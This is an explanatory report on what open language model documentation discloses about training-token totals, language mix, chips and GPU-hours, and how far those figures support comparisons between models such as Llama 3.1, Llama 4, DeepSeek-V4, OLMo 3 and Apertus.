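# Training tokens, language mix and hardware in open model documentation: what is disclosed and what it supports

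## What open model documentation is and which figures it gives

A large language model is a program that continues text one small unit at a time, using patterns learned from a very large collection of writing. Some developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, let anyone download their models, and they usually publish documents describing how they built them. These documents often give the amount of text used in training, its languages and sources, the chips used and the number of hours they ran.

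Outsiders use these figures to compare models, and governments have begun to write rules that depend on the amount of computation used to make a model. Readers need to know what each number includes to judge how far the figures support a fair comparison between models, and whether they are good enough for a regulator to apply such rules. The numbers are easier to understand with some knowledge of how developers make a model.

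### From text to a trained model

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each usually a word or part of a word. Different tokenizers cut the same text in different places. Meta built a new tokenizer for Llama 3.1, a family of models it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, reports that the average token holds 3.94 characters of English, up from 3.17 with the Llama 2 tokenizer. A million characters of English therefore come to about 315,000 tokens with the older tokenizer and 254,000 with the newer one.

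The model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in passages of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for most of its largest run.

Developers then train the model further on selected data, which some treat as a separate stage and others as the last part of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge (called midtraining), and then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach them to handle long documents. Meta did something similar with Llama 3.1, including about 800 billion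 tokens of long-document training, but calls all of it pretraining.

Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimization). Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. Post-training uses far less text than the earlier training, but it still took Ettinger and colleagues about nine of the roughly 56 days they needed for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model.

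Training computation is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Meta gives a figure of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining its largest Llama 3.1 model. The chips that do this arithmetic are called accelerators, and they include NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. They never reach their advertised top speed in a real training run, and the percentage of it they do reach is called utilization. Meta got about 400 trillion operations per second from each of 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, a utilization of 41%. Accelerator-hours, or GPU-hours, are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran, so a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000.

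The arithmetic depends on whether a model is dense or mixture-of-experts. The largest Llama 3.1 model is dense, meaning that every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. Meta chose this design to keep training stable. DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a routing component that sends each token to only a few of them. The computation per token depends on the parameters that token uses, called the active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the total.

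### Open-weight and fully open

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, but its training code and data may not be released. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either the training data or enough information to rebuild it. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and Olmo as fully open families. For Olmo 3, their team released the code, the training logs, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), the exact tokens used in training, and the larger 9-trillion-token pool from which they drew the pretraining text.

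Differences in what developers release affect what researchers can study. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training changes a model's use of what it has learned, using models from four developers. The researchers could compare Gemma 3 and Qwen3 before and after post-training. They knew the training data for OLMo and Apertus, and could follow the change through every stage for three of those models.

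People disagree about whether "fully open" should require the data itself. The Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires information about the data detailed enough that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system". *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025) explains that a developer must supply the complete training code but need not supply the data. The definition of "fully open" above follows this looser test. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) roughly follows it too, sorting 41 model releases into 27 open-weight and 14 open-source or reproducible ones before comparing their documentation.

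A company can publish its model weights and still disclose little else. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which reports the results of a yearly index of AI companies' disclosures, distinguishes openness (releasing model weights) from transparency (what a company tells the public). It calls DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, "quite opaque".

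### The documents and where they came from

Developers usually document a release in four places. The announcement is a blog post for a wide audience and tends to give round numbers, such as the token total and perhaps the number of chips. The repository is the page where people download the weights, most often on the hosting platform Hugging Face. The model card is a short document that serves as the repository's README file, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, and is the most likely place to find supported languages, chip type and hours. The technical report is the developer's long paper, and details of the data mix, cluster, utilization and total FLOP normally appear there if they are published at all. Islam and Zaman used the technical report as their main evidence for each release and filled gaps from cards and repositories. Some releases have no technical report, including Meta's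 Llama 4.

The model card, which people now search for training figures, grew out of a cluster of 2018 proposals prompted by worries about bias. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that every language dataset come with a description of whose language it contains. It cited surveys in which between 33% and 81% of papers at two conferences failed to name the language under study, which always seemed to be English. The proposed statement includes a standard tag for the language variety (en-US, for example), a prose description, the speakers' age, gender and native language, and an appendix on provenance for any dataset built from older ones.

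Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a sheet listing its characteristics and test results. The questions in their datasheet cover where the data came from, how the creators collected it, and whether the people in it knew and consented. They note that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

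Model cards were the companion document for the finished model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages, centred on test results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type. Its worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. The outline includes an entry for training data, though the paper cautions that this "may not be possible to provide in practice". The paper also says that the card does not require companies to reveal proprietary techniques. The outline has no entry for chips, hours or quantity of text, which is unsurprising given the models it was designed for.

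Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* puts "Hardware Type" and "Hours used" under "Environmental Impact", next to the cloud region, because readers need them to estimate carbon emissions. The template also has a field for languages and asks for one or two sentences on training data, but it has no separate field for a token count. Regulators are now interested in these figures, though the template was not designed for that purpose. Developers decide which fields to fill in, and Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says they may publish a model with no card at all.

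### The Llama 3.1 documentation, item by item

Llama 3.1 is a good example because Meta published an announcement, a model card and a technical report for it, all containing figures.

| | Announcement | Model card | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | over 15 trillion | about 15 trillion, also "15T+" | 15.6 trillion for the largest model |
| Languages | eight | eight supported, more in training | 8% of tokens "multilingual" |
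| Sources | none given | publicly available online data | much of it from the web; long account of cleaning |
| Chips | over 16,000 H100s | H100 80GB, no number | up to 16,384 H100s |
| Time | none given | 39.3 million GPU-hours | interruptions over a 54-day stretch |
| Computation | none given | none given | 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP |

The token figures agree only because two of them are rounded. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), gives "over 15 trillion tokens", and only the technical report gives 15.6 trillion. The 0.6 trillion difference is a third of the 1.8 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 2. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives one count for all three model sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and notes that it covers pretraining only. For post-training, Meta reports more than 25 million synthetic examples but no token total.

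The documents give little detail about the languages in the training data. The model card lists eight supported languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. It says training covered "a broader collection" but doesn't name the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a classifier that sorted documents into 176 languages, so Meta presumably had the counts, but it published only a split by type of content: roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual. The software developer Willison, in a blog post also titled *Introducing Llama 3.1*, called that note "somewhat opaque". Eight percent of 15.6 trillion tokens is about 1.2 trillion, but the documents don't show how much of that is Hindi and how much is Thai. Meta also raised the non-English share during the training run, so it is unclear whether the 8% describes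 the whole run.

Meta discloses even less about its data sources. The model card gives little more than "a new mix of publicly available online data". The technical report describes in more detail how Meta processed the text. Meta dropped sites with a lot of personal information, removed duplicates at the level of web address, document and line, and scored pages for quality. Neither document gives much information about whose data Meta used.

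The card is strongest on chips and hours. It lists 1.46 million GPU-hours for the smallest model, 7.0 million for the middle one and 30.84 million for the largest. If all 16,384 chips had worked on the largest model throughout, that would be about 78 days. The same table gives greenhouse gas emissions of 11,390 tons for the family, before any credit for renewable energy. Meta defines the hours as the total GPU time "required for training each model" but does not say whether that includes post-training, which the token count excludes. Dividing one figure by the other may therefore mix two different amounts of work.

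### Who reads the figures

Researchers want to explain why a model behaves as it does, and above all to know whether its test scores are genuine. If the training text contained the test questions, a high score may be partly memory. Ettinger and colleagues describe this problem in reinforcement learning, where most open experiments start from models with undisclosed training data. Where that data contained the test, random rewards could raise scores as much as correct ones. Researchers need the data or a good account of it to check for this, because a token total doesn't show whether the test was included.

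Developers who build products on someone else's model have simpler needs. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, note that card readers are often developers checking whether a model will let their own system meet laws and standards. They want to know which model suits the job, and a list of supported languages may be enough to rule one out. Meta's card, for example, puts use beyond the eight supported languages out of scope unless the developer fine-tunes the model and takes responsibility for the result.

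A list of the languages in the training data doesn't tell speakers of a smaller language how much of the text is in theirs, and it may be very little. They need the share of text in each language, which is one of the figures least often disclosed. Islam and Zaman found that 37 of 41 releases adequately documented the size of their data, but only two adequately documented its language composition. Bender has argued for years that leaving out information about language is misleading. In *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, Bender writes that work that doesn't name English as its language falsely appears to apply to all languages.

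Rights holders, such as authors, publishers and people whose personal data is on the web, want to know whether the training data includes their work or personal data, how the developer got it, and whether they can object, rather than token totals or percentage shares. "Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.) has questions on these points, including whether people can later withdraw their consent. Describing the data as "publicly available" answers none of them, since a page that anyone can read may still be under copyright.

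Regulators were the last group to start using these figures. Mitchell and colleagues listed policymakers among their intended readers, but expected them to want to know how a system might fail people. Some newer laws instead use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law presumes that a model falls under certain duties. The relevant figure is total FLOP, which Llama 3.1's technical report gives but its model card does not. An official with only the card would have to estimate it from parameters and tokens, or from GPU-hours and an assumed utilization.

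## What a training-token total counts

Most developers of open-weight models publish a token total, often in the first lines of the announcement. Strictly, this is the number of tokens a model processes in training, including repeats. Developers also use the term for the size of a dataset, the length of one training stage, or a sum over several versions of a model. These figures can differ by half or more for the same model.

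### From raw text to a total

A developer starts with raw text, mostly web pages, and discards a lot of it. Filters remove spam, unwanted languages and pages that score badly for quality. Deduplication then removes copies, and fuzzy deduplication also removes near-copies that differ by a few words. What remains is the stock of unique tokens. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses this measure for its code data, which grew by 28% in "fuzzily deduplicated unique tokens". The count depends on how alike two documents must be before the software drops one.

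Developers rarely train on their whole dataset exactly once. Skywork-13B's developers had 6 trillion tokens and used about 3.2 trillion, roughly half a pass, according to *training tokens per parameter*, a data table from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. For OLMo 2 32B, Tramel, who keeps an online table of open-weight models with quotations from their developers, records 1.5 passes and up to 6 trillion tokens, which implies about 4 trillion distinct tokens.

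A training run can also repeat some sources more than others. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a mid-training run of 500 billion tokens on a blend of about 380 billion unique tokens. The run used each natural source about once, so the repeated tokens presumably came from the machine-generated part.

Training on a repeated token takes as much computation as training on a new one but improves the model less. How much less depends on the number of repeats. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024), a forum post, summarises a 2023 paper as finding that about five passes over the same text work roughly as well as five times as much unique text, and that about fifteen still work acceptably. If so, OLMo 2 lost very little by making 1.5 passes over its data.

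Later training stages add to the count. GLM-5's developers pretrained it on 27 trillion tokens, and mid-training brought the total to 28.5 trillion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds up the published token counts for each stage of two smaller models. For OLMo 3 7B, midtraining and long-document training added 2.5% to the pretraining total. Post-training of the OLMo 3 family used another 45 billion tokens. SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.2 trillion afterwards, an increase of 40%, so the pretraining figure alone would badly understate its total.

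A total can also count planned tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the planned data mixture for each stage and notes that the model may have trained on fewer tokens. The first stage stopped after 6.4 trillion of the roughly 8 trillion tokens planned. Across all stages, the plan was about 9.8 trillion tokens, and the model trained on about 8.2 trillion.

In an invented example, a developer collects 40 trillion tokens of raw text. Filtering cuts this to 16 trillion, and deduplication then cuts it to 10 trillion. In pretraining, the model trains on 8 trillion of these once and the best 2 trillion three times, for a total of 14 trillion. Mid-training adds 1 trillion, of which 0.7 trillion comes from the same 10 trillion and 0.3 trillion is new. Post-training adds 0.05 trillion.

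| What the developer counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Raw text collected | 40 trillion |
| Unique tokens in the pretraining dataset | 10 trillion |
| Unique tokens seen by the end of mid-training | 10.3 trillion |
| Tokens processed in pretraining | 14 trillion |
| Tokens processed by the end of mid-training | 15 trillion |
| Tokens processed in all training | 15.05 trillion |

The developer could truthfully publish any of these numbers, but a reader who saw only "trained on a dataset of 10 trillion tokens" could not work out the 15 trillion figure.

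### The published totals

Readers often have to infer what a figure covers from the text around it. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives "more than 32T" tokens for two models, and the body gives pretraining totals of 32 trillion for the smaller model, Flash, and 33 trillion for the larger, Pro. *Motif 3* (2026), from Motif Technologies, is unusual in stating that its 12.5 trillion tokens are "measured with the Motif tokenizer".

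Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model card for a fully open family, lists 17 trillion training tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 19 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both totals include 15 trillion tokens from Apertus 1. The update added 2 trillion to the larger model and 4 trillion to the smaller one. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, gives the same amounts for the update in its release announcement, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

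OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the training total only as "trillions of tokens", though outsiders can infer a rough figure from the chip-hours. The per-model figures for Llama 4 below come from Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a hosted version of Meta's model card.

| Model | Published total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 379 billion | 366 billion in pretraining, 13 billion in fine-tuning | Epoch AI |
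| Llama 1 65B | 1.4 trillion | Pretraining, with some sources repeated | Epoch AI |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | Pretraining | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | Pretraining, including long documents | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | Pretraining | Epoch AI |
| OLMo 2 32B | up to 6 trillion | 1.5 passes over the data | Tramel |
| Llama 4 Scout | about 40 trillion | Pretraining, including images | Microsoft |
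| Llama 4 Maverick | about 22 trillion | Pretraining, including images | Microsoft |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | One dataset figure for all sizes | Tramel |
| gpt-oss-120b | "trillions" | Text only | OpenAI |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | Pretraining; later stages add 0.15 trillion | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | Pretraining and mid-training | *GLM-5* |
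| DeepSeek-V4 Flash / Pro | 32 / 33 trillion | Pretraining, including long documents | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Apertus 1.5 8B / 70B | 19 / 17 trillion | Cumulative; 15 trillion from Apertus 1 | Swiss AI |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | Pretraining | *Motif 3* |
| A.X K2 | about 8.2 trillion (sum of stages) | Tokens consumed before post-training | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |

Even the same developer can report different training-token totals for the same model. The original Llama 2 paper gives 2 trillion tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses, while Meta's later report on Llama 3.1 gives 1.8 trillion for Llama 2.

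### Llama 4: 22, 30 or 40 trillion

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the announcement of Scout and Maverick, describes an "overall data mixture" of "more than 30 trillion tokens" of text, images and video, more than double the mixture for Llama 3. Microsoft's copy of the model card gives about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* has the same two numbers and links to Meta's own card, so the discrepancy did not originate with Microsoft. If the announcement is counting tokens processed in training, its figure is correct for Scout but too high for Maverick.

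The card's token totals appear to count tokens actually processed, because they are consistent with its GPU-hours. Both models use 17 billion active parameters, so a token should take about the same amount of computation in each. Dividing the token totals by the GPU-hours (5.0 million for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick) gives 8.0 million tokens per GPU-hour for Scout and 9.2 million for Maverick, which is close enough to be believable. If both models had processed 30 trillion tokens, Maverick would have processed more than twice as many tokens per GPU-hour as Scout, despite having almost four times as many total parameters.

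It is less clear what the 30 trillion counts. It may be the size of a shared pool, in which case Maverick was trained on about three-quarters of it and Scout was trained on parts of it more than once. Meta's word "mixture" fits that reading. The figure also comes directly after a sentence about the training speed of Behemoth, a larger Llama 4 model that Meta had not finished training, so it could be Behemoth's. Differences in how mid-training is counted might explain why Scout's total is above 30 trillion, but not why Maverick's is below. Neither document gives the number of unique tokens or passes, which would show what the figure means.

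### What a total can hide

A training-token total counts synthetic text, which another model wrote, the same as human writing. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 40% were synthetic and another 15% were rewritten web pages. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens and generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the dataset. Pleias trained Baguettotron, a small model, on 200 billion tokens, all from a synthetic dataset built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. These figures are from Tramel, whose table still has "TBD" in the synthetic column for most models.

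Synthetic text also makes a count of unique tokens less meaningful. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used five prompts to rewrite good pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. Deduplication software that looks for matching wording would treat a reworded page as new, even though the page contains little new information. Other developers use such data too. NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection makes up about 70% of Motif 3's training corpus.

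Images and audio also become tokens, at rates that have little to do with the words in them. Apertus 1.5 uses 40 tokens for each second of audio, or 144,000 for an hour. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 12,000 text tokens at the common estimate of four tokens for every three words. The recording takes about twelve times as many tokens as its transcript. Swiss AI describes the tokens added in the update as a "multimodal mix" without giving the split, so the 8B model's 4 trillion extra tokens could contain a lot of text or fairly little.

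A model can also benefit from a larger model's training, which its own token total doesn't count. In distillation, a smaller model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for the next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a model for personal devices, describes logging the 256 highest-scoring candidates from the larger Muse Spark during that model's pretraining. For the first 95% of Glimmer's own pretraining, matching those scores was its only objective. Meta likewise distilled Maverick from Behemoth.

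Pruning, which removes parts of a trained model and then trains the rest a little more, creates a similar gap. If a developer prunes a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and retrains it on 0.1 trillion, both numbers accurately count part of its training. Enlarging a model raises the same problem. Falcon 3 10B began as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion tokens. Its developers expanded it to 10 billion parameters and trained it on another 2 trillion. Tramel lists 16 trillion for the result, although the full-sized model processed only 2 trillion of those tokens.

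### The same passage in different tokenizers

Tokens vary in size between tokenizers. *Motif 3* tests five tokenizers on the same 2 million characters of English Wikipedia. In the standard encoding, a plain English letter or space takes one byte, so the passage is about 2 million bytes long. The token counts below are that length divided by each tokenizer's rate in bytes per token.

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token, English | Tokens for the passage | Bytes per token, code |
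|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 5.68 | 352,000 | 4.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.73 | 423,000 | 3.80 |
| GPT-4o (o200k) | 4.70 | 426,000 | 3.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 4.61 | 434,000 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.51 | 443,000 | 3.68 |

Qwen3.5's tokenizer produces 26% more tokens than Motif 3's for the same text. Motif Technologies achieved the lower count by letting a token span several words, so "of the" can be one token. A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee a lower count. DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary has about half as many entries as Gemma 4's, but its tokenizer produces slightly fewer tokens for English text.

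Multiplying a token total by the tokenizer's average bytes per token gives a fairer measure of the amount of text. If Motif 3's 12.5 trillion training tokens were all English, they would amount to 71 trillion bytes, or 15.0 trillion tokens with DeepSeek-V4's tokenizer and 15.7 trillion with Qwen3.5's. *Motif 3* puts its training volume at "more than 15 trillion tokens" in any of the comparison tokenizers. That estimate may be slightly high, because it uses the English, Korean and mathematics samples but leaves out code, where Motif 3's tokenizer has a smaller advantage in bytes per token. If the training text were all code, the DeepSeek-V4 equivalent would be 13.4 trillion tokens. For Chinese text, DeepSeek-V4's tokenizer needs fewer tokens than Motif 3's.

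Conversion works only with rates measured on the same sample. Meta's figure of 3.94 characters per token for Llama 3.1 comes from different text, so it doesn't belong in this table. Some conversions to bytes measure the storage needed for token IDs instead of the length of the text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives 32 terabytes for SmolLM3's 8 trillion tokens because it allows four bytes for each ID.

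### Tokens per parameter

Dividing the total by the number of parameters shows how heavily a developer trained a model for its size. The usual benchmark is Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 per parameter. The research behind it found that this ratio was about the best use of a fixed amount of training computation. Developers now use far more tokens per parameter, partly because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

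Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 analysis by Somala and Edelman, which found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, or about 30-fold in three years. Recent models had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or about 400 tokens per parameter. The data table behind the analysis lists each model's parameters, dataset size and number of passes over the data, with notes on where the numbers came from. The 2026 ratios below are calculated the same way from the developers' published figures.

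| Model | Tokens per parameter, all parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 16 | 484 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 38 | 713 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 21 | 673 |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 40 | 947 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 113 | 2,462 |

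Part of the rise in tokens per parameter comes from the move to mixture-of-experts designs, which have few active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is almost exactly at the Chinchilla ratio if all its parameters are counted, and at 34 times that ratio if only active parameters are. Chinchilla was a dense model, so its ratio doesn't establish which count is right for a mixture-of-experts model. The ratio also depends on model size. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, which gives 286 and 29 tokens per parameter.

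Some of Epoch AI's inputs are also guesses. Its entry for Qwen-72B includes the note "Assuming not trained for multiple epochs" (passes through the data). For NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, it is unclear whether the last trillion tokens were new text or a partial second pass. The entry for Llama 1 implies 1.46 trillion tokens, slightly above Meta's 1.4 trillion. Errors of this size hardly affect a 30-fold trend, but they could change the order of two similar models.

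### Which comparisons a total supports

A very large gap between two token totals reliably indicates a difference in the amount of training text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are 87 times BLOOM's 379 billion, far more than different tokenizers or uncounted training stages could explain. But those factors could explain a gap of about a fifth between two developers' models, so Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens and DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion may represent about the same amount of text.

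Comparisons of token totals within one model family are more reliable if the tokenizer and training stages stayed the same. Both changed between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, while the total rose about eightfold, from 2 trillion to 15.6 trillion tokens. The newer tokenizer fits about 24% more English text into each token, so the amount of text would have grown nearly tenfold if all of it were English.

The developer's own token count is the right number for estimating computation and needs no conversion. A repeated or synthetic token takes as much computation as a new one, so the count should include every pass and stage of training. All of the tokens must also have gone through a model of the stated size.

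A training-token total is a poor guide to how much distinct human writing went into a model, and an even poorer guide to what the model knows. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, but their base versions scored 30.1 and 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions.

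## How language mix is reported

A training-token total covers all languages together. To find out how much German or Yoruba a model processed, a reader also needs the language mix, the share of the training data in each language. Some developers publish a figure for every language. Others give a combined share for all languages other than English, the number of languages, or nothing. The published figures are hard to compare because developers may count documents, bytes or tokens, and changing the unit can more than double a language's share.

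### From full tables to no disclosure

The most useful figure is the number of tokens in each language. *MrBERT* (2026) gives it for a family of encoders, which are models that turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. Its table covers 35 mostly European languages, plus code and mathematics. English has 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, or 67%, and Irish has 638 million, or 0.01%. Readers could not have inferred these counts from the number of people who speak each language. Hungarian has 122 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as Polish, which has far more speakers.

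BigScience, the international research collaboration that developed BLOOM, reported the model's language mix in bytes. The table in *BLOOM* (2022) shows 485 gigabytes of English in a dataset of 1.61 terabytes, or 30%. Simplified Chinese makes up 16% and Swahili 0.015%. The smallest entry, Chitumbuka, has 170,360 bytes, about the length of a short book. BigScience started with eight of the world's largest languages and let any group of three or more fluent participants add another if they helped choose and process the text. The list of languages, which doesn't include German, therefore partly reflects who volunteered.

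Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 89.70% of the training data was English and 8.38% was "unknown". German came next with 0.17%, and the 26 listed languages other than English add up to 1.9%. Meta must have selected heavily for English, since *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English makes up 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl and German 5.7%.

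For Llama 3.1, Meta replaced the table with a single share, 8% "multilingual" tokens. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) gives slightly more detail for Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to 1 trillion parameters. Multilingual text makes up 4% of its pretraining data, with about half of it in Romance languages and a tenth in Germanic ones. The two shares probably cover different languages. Ling's developers treat Chinese and English as the main languages, so their 4% seems to exclude both, while Meta's 8% presumably includes Chinese.

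A count of languages does not show how much of the training data is in each one. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 119 languages and dialects in Qwen3's training data, up from 29 for Qwen2.5. Counts also depend on what the developer treats as a language. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes BLOOM's dataset as "spanning 59 languages", but 13 of those are programming languages. The other 46 include simplified and traditional Chinese as separate entries.

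The first Apertus models have the largest language count, with *Apertus* (2025) listing 1,811 languages, or 1,868 combinations of language and script. The paper also gives the size of each dataset in each training stage, which allows a rough estimate of the non-English share. If training drew on the datasets in proportion to their size, about 5.8 trillion of the 70-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion tokens, or 39%, came from non-English web pages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) likewise breaks down the new text by dataset and stage instead of by language. Because the data is open, anyone with enough storage and time could count the languages directly.

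Some recent releases give neither a total token count nor a language mix. Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.8 has no token count, and the model has no technical report, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). The table below shows how much each form of disclosure reveals about German in the training data.

| Release | What the developer published | What it shows about German |
|---|---|---|
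| MrBERT | Tokens for each language | 174 billion tokens, 2.9% of the total |
| BLOOM | Bytes for each language | Not among the languages collected |
| Llama 2 | Percentage for each language | 0.17%, apparently of documents |
| Ling 2.0 | One share, split by language family | All Germanic languages together have about 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | One share for multilingual text | Some part of 8% |
| Qwen3 | Number of languages | No amount |
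| Qwen3.8 | Nothing | Nothing |

Outsiders have tried to estimate undisclosed mixes. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) had each model generate 100,000 texts, identified their languages, and used the result to estimate the pretraining mix. It checked the method by comparing its ranking of languages for Llama 2 with Meta's table. Comparing rankings does not test whether the estimated percentages are right.

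*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates the language mix of the text used to build a tokenizer. Most tokenizers start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair into a new token, so the order of the merges reflects how common each pair was in that text. From the 27,744 merges that Meta added for Llama 3, the researchers inferred that 48.5% of the text was non-English. This is far above the 8% in Llama 3.1's training data, presumably because Meta added the merges to improve the handling of other languages. The language mix used to build a tokenizer can therefore be very different from the mix used to train the model.

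*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* calculates its results under six possible mixes of English, Chinese, code, mathematics, dialogue and other languages, and reports the range.

### How developers identify languages

Web pages rarely come with reliable language labels, so developers use a classifier, a small program that estimates how likely a text is to be in each language it knows. For Llama 2, Meta used the fastText classifier and required a probability of at least 0.5 to assign a language. Documents below that threshold presumably account for the "unknown" category, which Meta says is partly programming code. The unknown category is 49 times as large as the German share, so if one in fifty of its documents were in German, the true German share would be about twice the published one.

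A classifier can only identify the languages it was built for. Meta's classifier for Llama 3.1 sorts documents into 176 languages, about a tenth of the number in Apertus's data. It would give a document in any other language either a wrong label or low confidence scores.

Classification errors affect the figures for small languages most, because there is so much English to mislabel. If a dataset had 900 million English documents and 3,000 in Scottish Gaelic, a classifier that mistook one English document in 100,000 for Gaelic would add 9,000 false ones. Three-quarters of the documents labelled Gaelic would then be English. Islam and Zaman cite a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues that found mislabelled languages in multilingual web datasets. BigScience asked for fluent speakers of each added language partly to avoid such errors.

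Closely related languages are also hard to tell apart. *MrBERT*'s table lists Serbian, Croatian and Serbo-Croatian in separate rows, though many texts could reasonably go in more than one.

Labeling each document with a single language hides any others in it. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), researchers ran a language classifier on every sentence in a random 1% of the documents in BLOOM's dataset, about 51 million. They found 0.54% Japanese, 0.28% Italian and 0.21% German, although BigScience had not intended to collect any of these languages. Some of this text came from documents that mix languages, some may have come from comments in computer code, and some may have been misclassified. The measured German share is slightly higher than the one Meta published for Llama 2.

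### Sampling during training

Even an accurate table may describe the dataset rather than the text the model processed. Developers often show a model more of its smaller languages than their size would suggest. A common method is temperature sampling, which raises each language's share to a power below one and then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

new share of language *i* = pᵢ^α / (p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₙ^α)

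Here p is a language's share of the dataset and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose three languages make up 90%, 9% and 1% of a dataset. With α = 0.5, their shares in training become 70%, 22% and 7%. If the model trains on as many tokens as the dataset contains, it goes through the smallest language's text about seven times and leaves out more than a fifth of the largest language's text. Too much repetition can make a model memorize a small language's text instead of learning from it, so some developers cap the number of repeats.

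Meta trained Llama 2 more heavily on its "most factual sources", but doesn't say whether the language table describes the data before or after that adjustment.

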